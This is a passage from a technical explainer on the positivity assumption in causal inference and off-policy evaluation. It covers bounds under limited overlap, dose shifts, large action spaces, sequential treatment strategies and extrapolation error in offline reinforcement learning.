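Trying many thresholds and reporting the narrowest ordinary interval would be misleading, because that interval may be narrow by luck. Susmann and colleagues use a bootstrap that adjusts all the intervals together, so the analyst can report the narrowest and keep the stated coverage. They also replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, because a tiny error in a fitted propensity could move a patient across a sharp one. The gradual version can only widen the bounds, so they remain valid. In their simulations of rare treatments, these intervals were shorter than ordinary ones and contained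 the true effect more often.

*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* combines an ordinary interval for well-covered people with a smoothness-based interval for the rest. Adding the endpoints of two 97.5% intervals gives a 95% interval for the whole population. The paper tests this on data from an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work. The researchers created poor overlap by selecting people from the experiment, and took L from the 95th percentile of the slopes among well-covered people. As overlap got worse, intervals from the trimmed sample contained the effect for the whole population less often. The smoothness-based interval contained the contribution of the poorly covered people in all 100 runs of every scenario, which suggests that it was wider than it needed to be.

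The same approach works for changes in exposure. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) study rules that change each person's actual exposure, for example by cutting it by 10%. In their main simulations, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true effect between 59% and 97% of the time, depending on the scenario, while their own intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. Intervals from a trimmed sample describe a different population, so they contained the original effect less often as more data narrowed them, on average 37% of the time with 500 people and 5% with 5,000.

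Koo and colleagues then asked whether lower pesticide exposure would reduce high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. For cuts of up to 20% in all seven types of pesticide together, at least 97% of the resulting exposures resembled ones in the data, and their method gave results close to the standard one's. But a 20% cut in neonicotinoids alone would leave nearly half the women with combinations of exposures outside the range of the data, because exposure to neonicotinoids tends to rise and fall with exposure to several of the other types.

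For cuts of 12% or more in neonicotinoids alone, the standard method found a lower risk of high blood pressure, while the new intervals included zero. For these intervals, Koo and colleagues assumed that risk changes by at most 15 percentage points when one exposure changes by a standard deviation. They based this limit on slopes in the data and acknowledge that nobody can generally verify that such a limit is large enough. In their simulations, coverage was still 97% when the limit was half the correct size, but fell to 93% when it was a quarter.

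### Are the bounds too wide to use?

People often complain that bounds are too wide to help anyone decide. If a new policy took unsupported actions in 90% of cases, for example, the worst-case bounds on its value would span 90% of the possible range. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes partial identification as keeping validity while giving up point estimates, but a director who has to choose a drug may not find that a good trade.

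The usual reply is that, with the same data, a narrower range requires stronger assumptions. The table shows how the range for the original clinic shrinks as the director adds assumptions about severe patients on B.

| Assumption | u | Recovery rate if everyone gets B | Advantage over B for mild, A for severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| They recover no more often than mild patients on B | 0 to 0.7 | 0.56 to 0.70 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
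| Their recovery rate differs from that of mild patients by at most 30 points, the gap seen on A | 0.4 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Both of these | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| B adds 10 points for everyone (the additive model) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The additive model gives a precise answer of 0.64 because its assumption removes all 20 points of width. The table also shows that a weaker assumption, the 30-point limit, is enough for the director to favor B for everyone, so a doctor who doubts that conclusion knows to challenge that limit. Assuming that severe patients do no better than mild ones is probably safer, but it doesn't settle the choice.

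This reply is convincing for worst-case bounds, whose width depends only on the unsupported actions and the range of outcomes. It is less convincing for the intervals studies report, because part of their width comes from sampling error and part from cautious methods, such as gradual thresholds and intervals that cover the truth more often than their stated rate. A study should therefore report the estimated bounds separately from the confidence interval around them, so readers can tell whether a larger sample would help.

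As with the outcome models, the range for the whole clinic can be narrow even when the effect on the patients who would get an untried drug is very uncertain. A doctor treating one of the sickest patients in the clinic with the cutoff at 0.8 needs the range for those patients, 0.5 to 0.9, rather than the clinic-wide range of 0.68 to 0.72.

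## What does positivity mean for continuous doses and very large action sets?

Suppose the clinic's doctors now choose the dose of drug B as well as which of the two drugs to give, and that a mild patient is equally likely to get any dose from 0 to 100 milligrams. The probability of any exact dose, such as 50 milligrams, is then zero. Positivity, read literally, therefore fails for every dose, even though the doctors use the whole range.

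This kind of zero is harmless if two conditions hold. First, the density of doses, which is the probability per milligram, must be above zero around the dose being evaluated. Here it is 0.01 everywhere, so a tenth of mild patients get a dose within 5 milligrams of 50. Second, the recovery rate must change continuously with the dose. The rate at exactly 50 milligrams is then the limit of the average rates in smaller and smaller windows around 50. Without continuity, the data could not rule out any value for that rate. The same reasoning at every dose identifies the dose-response curve, which gives the average outcome if everyone got a particular dose.

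With a finite sample, the window can't shrink to zero width. Kernel smoothing averages the outcomes of patients whose doses are near the target, usually giving more weight to the closest. Suppose the true recovery rate is 70% at 50 milligrams and falls along a smooth curve to 45% at 0 and 100 milligrams. The table shows the error of an unweighted average over 1,000 mild patients.

| Window around 50 mg | Patients in it | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
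|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 mg | 100 | −0.001 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| ±20 mg | 400 | −0.013 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| ±30 mg | 600 | −0.030 | 0.019 | 0.036 |

A wider window includes more patients but treats more distant doses as if they were 50 milligrams. The window should therefore narrow as the sample grows, so the estimate improves more slowly as records are added. If the curve has a second derivative, halving the typical error takes about 5.7 times as many records, rather than the usual 4.

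A range of doses that nobody receives is a real gap in overlap. If severe patients never get more than 40 milligrams, a window around 70 contains no severe patients until it extends 30 milligrams to either side, however many patients the clinic treats. Assuming that the dose-response curve is continuous doesn't help estimate the response at 70, because a continuous curve known only up to 40 can take any value there.

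### Raising each dose a little

Few real policies would give everyone the same exact dose. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*, point out that it is hard even to imagine an intervention that makes everyone exercise for exactly 30 minutes. They study modified treatment policies, which calculate each person's new dose from the one that person would otherwise have received. One example raises doses by δ where that is feasible:

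d(a, x) = a + δ if a ≤ u(x) − δ, and d(a, x) = a otherwise,

where a is the patient's actual dose and u(x) is the highest dose that patients of kind x ever get. The support condition is that whenever dose a occurs among patients of kind x, the new dose d(a, x) must also occur among patients of kind x.

Suppose the clinic raises mild patients' doses by 10 milligrams. The feasibility limit keeps patients above 90 at their current doses, because the increase would move them to doses between 100 and 110, which nobody has received. Recorded patients below 10 milligrams get a weight of 0, because nobody would have such a low dose under the new policy. Those between 10 and 90 get a weight of 1, and those above 90 get a weight of 2, because they represent both themselves and the patients who move up to their doses. By comparison, estimating the effect of exactly 50 milligrams with the ±5 window gives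 each patient in the window a weight of 10, and this weight grows without limit as the window narrows.

The limit has to be right for each kind of patient. If the analyst set the limit at 100 milligrams for everyone, a severe patient on 35 would move to 45, where there are no data. An upper limit also doesn't protect against a gap in the middle of the dose range. If some patients got doses up to 40 or above 60 but nothing in between, the same move from 35 to 45 would again lead to a dose with no data.

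Satisfying the support condition doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Díaz and colleagues discuss a policy that raises everyone who exercises for less than 30 minutes to exactly 30. Even if many people already exercise for 30 minutes or slightly more, no estimator can achieve the usual root-n rate without further assumptions, because the policy moves many people to a single exact value.

Large shifts are also a problem when doses have no sharp upper limit. If doses follow a bell curve, every dose has a density above zero, so any shift satisfies the support condition, but the weights can still be extreme.

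| Increase in everyone's dose, in standard deviations | Effective sample size, as a share of the actual one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% |

tmle3shift's *Variable Importance Analysis with Stochastic Interventions*, a guide to a statistical software package, describes one response. It compares the density at a patient's dose after the shift with the density before it, and leaves the patient's dose unchanged if the ratio is above a chosen limit. With a limit of 2 and a shift of one standard deviation, about 12% of patients would keep their doses. The result then describes a policy that moves only the other 88%.

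Shifting one of several correlated exposures is even harder. In the pesticide data that Koo and colleagues analyzed, five of the seven types had pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. If two exposures follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.70, raising one by a standard deviation while holding the other fixed reduces the effective sample size to 14% of the actual sample size. With a correlation of 0.88, it falls to about 1%. When such a shift produces combinations of exposures that don't appear in the data, the bounds described earlier are one option.

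### A thousand actions in ten categories

When there are many separate actions, each one also has few records, but films or products have no natural distance between them as doses do. Suppose a streaming platform has 1,000 films and picks one uniformly at random for each visitor. A new policy would choose one film for each visitor. Among 10,000 records, only about 10 contain the film the new policy would have chosen, and each of those has a weight of 1,000. If visitors stream 10% of the new policy's choices, a single stream adds 0.1 to the estimate, and the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the rate being estimated.

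Now suppose the films fall into 10 equally common genres, and only the genre affects whether a given visitor streams the film. Then every record with a film of the right genre is informative. There are about 1,000 of these, each with a weight of 10, so the standard error falls to about 0.01.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, generalize this idea. An embedding e is a set of features that describes an action, such as a film's genre and director. Their estimator, marginalized inverse propensity scoring, or MIPS, replaces the weight for each action with a weight for its embedding:

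w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, b),

where the numerator is the probability of embedding e under the target policy and the denominator is its probability under the behavior policy. The estimate is the average of w × Y over the records. It is unbiased if two conditions hold. Every embedding the target policy can produce must have some chance of occurring under the behavior policy, and the action must have no direct effect, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the embedding.

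The first condition can hold when ordinary positivity fails. In Saito and Joachims's example, the target policy takes the first of three actions 20% of the time, but the behavior policy never takes it. The rest of the time, the target policy takes the second action, which has an ordinary weight of 4. Each action can produce any of three embeddings, with different probabilities.

| Embedding | Probability under the behavior policy | Probability under the target policy | Weight |
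|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

The ordinary weights average 0.8, which reveals the missing 20%. The embedding weights average 1, so their average no longer shows the gap, and the estimate depends on the no-direct-effect assumption instead. In the original clinic, an analyst who treated A and B as the same category would conclude that u, the recovery rate of severe patients on B, is 0.3, the same as on A. Mild patients recover at different rates on the two drugs, which contradicts the assumption. With thousands of actions, an analyst may have too few records of each to notice such differences, and has no records with which to test the assumption for an action nobody took.

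When the assumption fails, the estimator averages the outcomes of actions that share an embedding. Suppose 12% of visitors stream one film when they are shown it, 8% stream another of the same genre, and the platform shows the two equally often. The estimate for a policy that always shows the first film is 10%, which is 2 points too low. Adding features that distinguish the films would reduce this bias but raise the variance. With enough features to identify every film, the weights return to their original size.

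### How well do embeddings work?

Saito and Joachims first tested the method on simulated data in which the outcome depended only on the embedding. With 10,000 records, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 1.4 times that of MIPS when there were 10 actions and 12.4 times when there were 5,000. In another test, they removed support for up to 900 of 1,000 actions. MIPS was unaffected when it used the true embedding weights but became less accurate when it used estimated weights. The error of ordinary weighting fell as more actions lost support, because its variance fell by more than its bias rose.

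They then hid some of the embedding's 20 features from the estimator, which violates the no-direct-effect assumption. MIPS was most accurate with four features hidden, because the lower variance outweighed the added bias. The results were more modest on real records from an online fashion store with 240 items. There, MIPS with all the features did about as well as ordinary weighting, and a version that selected features automatically beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of repeated samples.

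Later methods try to reduce the bias from coarse categories. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, by Saito, Ren and Joachims, proposes weighting only clusters of actions and using an outcome model for the differences within each cluster. If the model predicted 11% and 7% for the two films above, each 1 point too low, the method would use the records to estimate that shared error and correct the better film's estimate to 12%. But if the platform had never shown the better film, the 4-point difference between the two would come entirely from the model.

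Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, learn the embedding from the records and let it depend on the case as well as the action. In their example, a dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another, so it shouldn't have the same embedding for both. Their training objective combines the error in predicting outcomes with terms based on upper bounds on the bias and variance of MIPS. On both simulated data and the fashion-store data, they report lower errors than an earlier method that learned embeddings only by predicting outcomes. However, their variance bound assumes ordinary positivity, so the method is better suited to actions that were rarely taken than to ones that were never taken.

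*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) instead uses an outcome model in which actions share hidden factors, so records of one action provide information about others. Aouali proves that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even when the logging policy doesn't support every action. The guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the assumed model, so it can fail for a particular problem that the model describes badly. Aouali also argues that, for learning a policy, the difficulty of optimizing over many actions can matter more than the accuracy of the estimates. In tests with up to a million actions, simpler, easier-to-optimize objectives consistently did better than sophisticated estimators.

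### Actions that did not exist yet

A film added to the catalog yesterday has a propensity of zero for every visitor in last month's records. As with any other unsupported action, a doubly robust estimate for that film has the outcome model's full error.

London and Joachims derive an upper limit on the outcome model's error under the target policy in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*. One part of the limit, called the discrepancy, measures how much the disagreement between two candidate models can differ between the logged actions and the target policy's actions. World 0 and World 1 are an extreme case, since they agree on every recorded action but disagree completely about severe patients on B. An analyst can estimate the discrepancy without outcomes for the new actions. Another part is the lowest combined error that any candidate model could achieve on the logged and target actions,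 which can't be calculated without those outcomes. The limit is therefore useful only if the analyst has reason to believe that one of the candidate models is accurate for both sets of actions.

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* presents two estimators that use extra information about the actions and are unbiased under alternative assumptions that don't require full support. Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, develop a similar idea for new actions that combine familiar features. Suppose a platform has shown three of four possible thumbnails for a film, with these click rates:

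| | Title at the top | Title at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Small title | 4% | 5% |
| Large title | 6% | Never shown |

If the effects of size and position add together, the missing rate is 7%. The same assumption gave a recovery rate of 0.40 for severe patients on B. Kishimoto and colleagues start from an existing method that requires this additivity and a logging policy that has used every value of every feature. The second requirement isn't always enough. If the platform had put every large title at the bottom and every small one at the top, it would have used every value, but nobody could separate the effect of size from that of position.

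Kishimoto and colleagues' method allows some features to interact. This assumes less about outcomes but requires broader records, because the logging policy must have used every combination of those features. If all the features can interact, the records must include every possible action, so no action can be new. Kishimoto and colleagues combine this method with a doubly robust one for existing actions. Giving the first method more weight makes the learned policy choose new actions more often, but it doesn't make the predictions about those actions more reliable.

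### When other people's treatments matter

One person's vaccination can protect others, so a person's outcome can depend on their contacts' vaccinations as well as their own. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional contact. To learn how much a vaccine protects someone who has no vaccinated contacts, researchers need to observe both vaccinated and unvaccinated people in that situation.

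If each person is vaccinated independently with probability p, the chance that none of someone's d contacts is vaccinated is (1 − p)^d. This chance becomes very small when d is large, which Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) describe as a failure of positivity in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, although it is never exactly zero when p is below 1. The table shows how fast the chance shrinks as d grows when p = 1/2.

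| Number of contacts | Chance that no contact is vaccinated | Weight of a vaccinated person with no vaccinated contacts | Same weight under a design that uses the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 64 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,048 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | About 2.1 million | 42 |

A fair coin gives everyone an equal chance of each treatment, so checking only individual propensities would show perfect overlap. Karwa and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the outcomes, no unbiased estimator can avoid the exponential growth in variance under this design. Recording only whether a person has any vaccinated contacts doesn't help, because the comparison still needs people who have none.

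The last column shows a design they propose for a known network. It gives each person a random number and selects those whose number is lower than all of their contacts' numbers. Each selected person has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the vaccine, and none of their contacts get it. A person with d contacts has a 1 in d + 1 chance of selection, so the weight is 2(d + 1), which grows only linearly with d.

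Researchers who can't change the design can instead estimate how much vaccination protects a person when each contact is vaccinated with probability one half. Every record is then relevant and has a weight of only 2. But the estimate applies to a population in which about half of people are vaccinated, and the protection could be very different in one where hardly anyone is.

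## What does positivity require when treatment decisions come in sequence?

Doctors often treat an illness over many visits and change the treatment as the patient's condition changes. Researchers usually call a target policy for such a series of decisions a strategy or regime. The strategy specifies what to do at each visit given the patient's history, meaning the health measurements and treatments recorded up to then.

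Sequential positivity applies the general form of the condition at every visit. For each history h that patients can reach by following the strategy, and each treatment a:

if π(a | h) > 0, then b(a | h) > 0.

In *Estimating the Comparative Effectiveness of Feeding Interventions*, a study of children in intensive care, positivity means that patients who have followed a strategy so far must have some chance of following it in the next period, whatever their measurements. The condition doesn't apply to histories that the strategy never produces. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* gives a stricter version, in which every admissible treatment must be possible after every possible history. That version suits a search for the best strategy, because any of those treatments might be part of it.

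### The g-formula

Suppose the clinic's doctors flip a coin to choose each mild patient's first drug. The patients return after a month, and the doctors take their condition into account in the second treatment decision. The table covers patients who started on B.

| Condition at second visit | Share of patients | Chance of getting B again | Recovery rate after B at both visits |
|---|---|---|---|
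| Stable | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Worse | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.3 |

The director wants to know what the recovery rate would be if everyone took B at both visits. Among patients who did, 74% recovered. This figure is too high because the doctors were less likely to repeat B for patients who had got worse. Comparing only patients in the same condition at the second visit would miss any benefit B has in keeping patients stable, because that condition is partly a result of the first drug.

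James Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. Dawid and Constantinou describe how to compute it by working backward from the outcome:

1. Take the average outcome for each history that ends with the second drug. Here, these are 0.8 for stable patients and 0.3 for worse ones.
2. Average those results over the conditions that follow the first drug. This gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

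If patients had differed at the first visit, a third step would average over those differences. In general, for two visits with conditions l₁ and l₂ and drugs a₁ and a₂, the formula is

V = Σ p(l₁) Σ p(l₂ | l₁, a₁) μ(l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂),

where μ is the average recorded outcome after that history. The doctors' probabilities of choosing each drug don't appear in it. The formula relies on exchangeability at every visit.

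Now suppose the doctors never repeat B for patients who got worse. Nobody has the history "B, worse, B", so the 0.3 in step 1 becomes an unknown number v. The result is 0.64 + 0.2v, which could be from 0.64 to 0.84. Everyone who took B twice was stable, so their recovery rate is 0.8, which would be the right answer only if v were also 0.8. An analyst who checked overlap only at the first visit would miss the problem, because both treatments are equally likely at that visit.

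A gap at the first visit would leave more unknown. If no patient had started on B, the records would lack both the share of patients who stay stable on it and their recovery rates. In a longer sequence, everything after the first missing action is unknown unless the analyst can fill it in with something like a mechanistic model.

### Strategies that respond to the patient

"Give B at both visits" is a static strategy, because it fixes the whole sequence in advance. A dynamic strategy lets each treatment depend on the patient's history. One example is "start with B, then repeat it for stable patients and switch worse ones to A". If 40% of patients who switch recover, the dynamic strategy's recovery rate is

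0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

This strategy satisfies positivity and the static one doesn't, because it never requires B for a patient who got worse. More patients also follow it, 30% of the total compared with 20%. But not every dynamic strategy satisfies positivity. Evaluating one that repeated B only for patients who got worse would require the records that are missing.

Jensen, Lange and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of change in a study of how controlling arterial oxygen levels over time affects the risk of death among ventilated patients in intensive care. They considered trimming the population and making the intervention more dynamic or more random. They used simulations to show that these approaches help restore positivity but change the quantity the study estimates.

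Jensen and colleagues also introduce a variable for "inability to intervene". It might record, for example, that a patient's lungs were too damaged for staff to reach the desired oxygen level. They show that such a variable is often a confounder that changes over time, and that it is essential for dealing with structural violations. With it, an analyst could evaluate a strategy of controlling oxygen whenever possible.

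### How overlap thins with each step

Few patients may follow a long strategy from start to finish, even when every action is possible. If a patient's treatment matches the strategy with probability 1/2 at each of ten visits, only 1 in 1,024 patients follows it throughout. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would do so on average.

| Chance of matching at each visit | 5 visits | 10 visits | 20 visits |
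|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 |

A patient's importance weight is now a product with one ratio for each visit:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀, where rₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ).

When the chance of matching is 1/2, each ratio is 2 for patients who match and 0 for those who don't. Its mean is 1, and its second moment (the mean of its square) is ½ × 2² + ½ × 0² = 2. If the ratios are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of the second moments:

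E[w²] = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The mean weight is still 1, so the effective sample size is roughly n / E[w²]. For 10,000 patients, this is about 10, the number who followed the strategy throughout. More generally, if the one-step ratios are independent and have the same distribution, the second moment of the whole weight is the second moment of a single ratio, raised to the power of the number of steps (Chen and colleagues, Observation 2). Real visits are rarely independent, so the second moment can grow faster or slower than this.

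Stabilized weights usually vary less, but *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are still products and can become highly variable over a long follow-up. Evaluating a strategy that departs less from existing practice can help much more. For example, doubling the odds of B at each visit changes a probability of 1/2 to 2/3, so the ratio is 4/3 when B is chosen and 2/3 otherwise, and the second moment is 10/9. Over ten visits, the second moment grows to only about 2.9, which leaves an effective sample size of about 35% of the actual one.

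In van der Laan Lab's *positivity assumption violations and tmle for longitudinal data* (2019), students raise a related concern that dividing the follow-up into more time points seems to threaten positivity further. Finer divisions don't always reduce the number of people who follow a strategy. If 90% of patients stay on a drug for a month, the 30 daily probabilities of staying on it also multiply to 0.9. The threat to positivity grows when the strategy itself becomes more precise, for example by requiring patients to start on day 40 instead of at any time in the second month.

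### What a single gap destroys

Suppose again that the doctors never repeat B for patients who got worse. The 20% of patients who took B twice each have a weight of 4, so the mean weight is 0.8. As before, the shortfall of 0.2 from 1 is the chance that the strategy requires an unsupported action. If a ten-visit strategy had a 0.2 chance of this at every visit, it would avoid unsupported actions for only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of patients. Worst-case bounds on the recovery rate would then be 89 percentage points wide.

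A gap eliminates all overlap between the strategy's histories and the recorded histories only if the strategy is certain to reach it. Chen and colleagues overstate this effect in Observation 1, where they claim that a single gap makes the two distributions "mutually singular", meaning that they don't overlap at all. In the clinic, 80% of patients on the static strategy would never meet the gap, and the records contain histories like theirs. The proof of Observation 1 shows only that some histories that are possible under the strategy have probability zero in the records. This violates absolute continuity, the condition that Dawid and Constantinou require, but the recovery rate must still lie between 0.64 and 0.84. With mutual singularity, the records alone could not rule out any rate from 0 to 1.

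### Why trimming is harder after treatment starts

An analyst can't remove the gap at the second visit by trimming on first-visit characteristics, because nobody knows at that point which patients will get worse. Dropping patients when they get worse means selecting on something that treatment affects, and McClean and Díaz (2025) warn in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* that this can introduce collider bias. Suppose frail patients usually get worse on A but stay stable on B. Dropping everyone who got worse would remove most of the frail patients from the A group but few from the B group. The two groups would no longer be comparable, even though a coin flip assigned patients to A or B.

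One alternative is a "flip" intervention, which moves patients to the desired treatment at each visit only where the records provide enough support. In the clinic, flipping patients towards B at both visits produces the dynamic strategy described earlier. But early treatment affects later health, which affects who gets flipped later. McClean and Díaz note that two flip interventions can therefore have different results even if the static strategies they are based on would give every patient the same outcome.

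McClean and Díaz's own method takes the difference between each patient's outcomes under the two static strategies and weights it by the propensities the patient would have had under both. If each patient's two outcomes are the same, the effect is zero, as it should be. But no one could carry out the corresponding intervention or test it in an experiment, because no patient can live through both histories. The method also needs a stronger exchangeability assumption, and if patients' health would develop too differently under the two strategies, its formula can give zero even when the real effect isn't zero. McClean and Díaz don't recommend either approach in general, since the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to understand a mechanism or evaluate a practical policy.

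### When an overlap cohort is not enough

The statin analysis mentioned earlier comes from *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, which tested weighting on millions of British health records. The researchers tried to recover the effects of statins and blood-pressure drugs on cardiovascular disease, which are broadly known from trials. Their weights combined the inverse probabilities of a patient's initial treatment, of staying on that treatment, and of remaining under observation. They then repeated the analysis in an "overlap cohort", which excluded people for whom any of these probabilities was 1% or less. The table shows one set of results for statins in men. A relative risk below 1 would mean that statins protect against disease.

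| Years of sustained treatment | Effective sample size, everyone | Effective sample size, overlap cohort | Relative risk, overlap cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 56.2% | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 34.6% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 13.3% | 1.43 |
| 10 | About one person | 2.4% | 1.28 |

The restriction helped a lot but didn't solve the problem at five and ten years. The product of three probabilities can be far below 1% even if each one is above it. In the ten-year analysis, the largest combined weight among untreated men was about 10,200. Also, few people stayed on treatment that long. In a related analysis, only 551 of the 8,463 men who began on statins alone kept to that treatment and remained under observation for ten years.

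The relative risks suggest that statins cause cardiovascular disease, contrary to the trials. Poor overlap can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the estimate is furthest from the trial results at one year, when overlap is best. Confounding probably contributed. The researchers point out that people in the treated group were already taking statins when the study began, so their records may not show the health problems that led to the prescription.

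### Finding gaps in a sequence

*Is Checking for Sequential Positivity Violations Getting You Down?* (Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues, 2025) extends PoRT, the tree-based search described earlier, to several time points. The extended algorithm, sPoRT, can search each visit separately or pool the visits, and it works for both static and dynamic strategies. Searching separately is better for finding a gap that exists at only one visit, while pooling gives the tree more data. The *PoRT package* for R includes both PoRT and sPoRT, although its developers still describe it as a working version.

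Computing the mean weight after each visit can also help locate a gap. With the clinic's gap, the mean weight is 1 after the first visit and 0.8 after the second.

For continuous treatments, *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) describes a method based on how much of the data lies near the cases and doses of interest. The paper briefly applies it to four time points from CHAPAS-3, a trial of HIV treatment in children. One strategy sets the exposure to 1 at every time point, while another raises it to 10 at the third and then returns it to 1. The second strategy has almost no support from the spike onward, even though the final exposure is ordinary. This is probably because hardly any children had such a spike, so the data contain little about what would follow it.

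### Weighting states instead of histories

An analyst who only needs a long-run average can avoid the product of weights. In a hypothetical chronic illness, patients are either stable or having a flare-up each month, and doctors choose each month's drug, A or B, with a coin flip. After a month on B, 80% of patients are stable, compared with 60% after a month on A, whatever their condition was before. In the long run, patients are stable in 70% of months, but would be stable in 80% if they always took B.

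| Condition and drug | Share of months in the records | Share of months if everyone always took B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, on B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| Flare-up, on B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Stable, on A | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Flare-up, on A | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each month by its ratio gives 0.35 × 2.29 = 0.80, the correct share of stable months. Every month on B is useful, even if the patient took A in all the others. The second moment of these weights is about 2.1 regardless of the length of follow-up, whereas the second moment of the product of weights would double with each additional month.

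Chen and colleagues describe this approach as replacing the difficulty of the product with a problem of coverage and mixing. Coverage means that every combination of condition and drug that occurs under the strategy must also occur in the records. If doctors never gave B during flare-ups, the second ratio would be 0.20 / 0, and the original gap would be back. Mixing means that patients' conditions must settle into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where they started.

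The recorded condition must also include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If B became less effective after months of use, the condition would have to include the length of use, and long uninterrupted use of B would be as rare in the records as before. The analyst must also estimate how often each condition would occur under a strategy that nobody may have followed.

Ke and colleagues adapt the idea to medical studies with limited follow-up, using a separate ratio for each time interval. They model how patients' health changes and use the models to simulate patients under the strategy. They then train a classifier to distinguish the simulated patients from recorded patients who followed the strategy, and get the ratio from its predicted odds. The true ratio averages the full-history weights of all patients who reach the same state, so it can't vary more than those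 weights do. Ke and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee a more precise effect estimate in a finite sample. Their doubly robust version still needs the simulated patients to be realistic, and if no patient in some condition ever received the drug, the simulation models would have to extrapolate.

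## What happens when a learned agent relies on values for actions missing from its data?

When an analyst evaluates one policy, the estimate may be too high or too low. But an agent that learns a policy compares many estimates and acts on the highest, so it tends to choose ones that are too high.

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions missing from its data. Each has a true average reward of 0.5, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 0.31 on average. With 100 such actions, the average error in the highest estimate would be 0.50.

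If the agent also has a well-recorded action whose true reward of 0.6 it knows exactly, at least one of the ten unrecorded actions will still look better 97.5% of the time. The agent then chooses an unrecorded action, expecting about 0.81 and getting 0.5. The problem is smaller when errors are similar across actions, because the highest estimate then stands out less.

An agent that can act and observe the results will correct this mistake. It tries the overrated action, gets 0.5 on average and lowers its estimate. Typically, about three of the ten actions have estimates above 0.6, so the agent soon returns to the recorded action. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset never gets that feedback, however long it trains.

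### How errors reach earlier decisions

In a sequence of decisions, the same errors can also distort the values of well-recorded actions. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s by moving it towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every action a′ available in the next state, including any that the data lack.

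Suppose all rewards are zero and every state has ten unrecorded actions with errors like those above. At the last step, the action with the highest estimated value is overestimated by 0.31. That error enters the value of the recorded action one step earlier. If the model's estimates for the unrecorded actions there center on the same inflated value, taking the maximum adds another 0.31. After ten steps, the overestimate is 3.1. If there is no last step and γ = 0.99, the overestimate levels off at about 31.

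Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset, with a separate table entry for each state and action, finds the optimal values for a different problem, in which taking an unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value the programmer set for its entry. In the clinic, the agent would give severe patients drug A if the initial value were 0 and drug B if it were 1.

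In a table, an action missing from the data keeps its initial value, which a programmer might recognize. In a neural network, training on the recorded actions also changes the estimates for all the others. The network returns an estimate of how severe patients would do on B whether or not any data support it, and you can't tell from the number alone whether it is well supported or arbitrary.

The agent therefore needs a separate record of what the data cover. Li's evaluator for tool-choosing software checks the logging probabilities. If a policy would use a tool that the logging policy never used, the evaluator reports the policy's value as "not identified" instead of substituting a model's prediction. Li also notes that a tool can be permitted without appearing in the logs.

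Fujimoto and colleagues studied the problem on a simulated hopping robot, using an algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In one test, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, which came from only one agent's actions. The other agent performed worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

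In the two-agent test, random noise in the recorded actions gave every action some chance of being taken, so the failure came from sparse data rather than strict violations of positivity.

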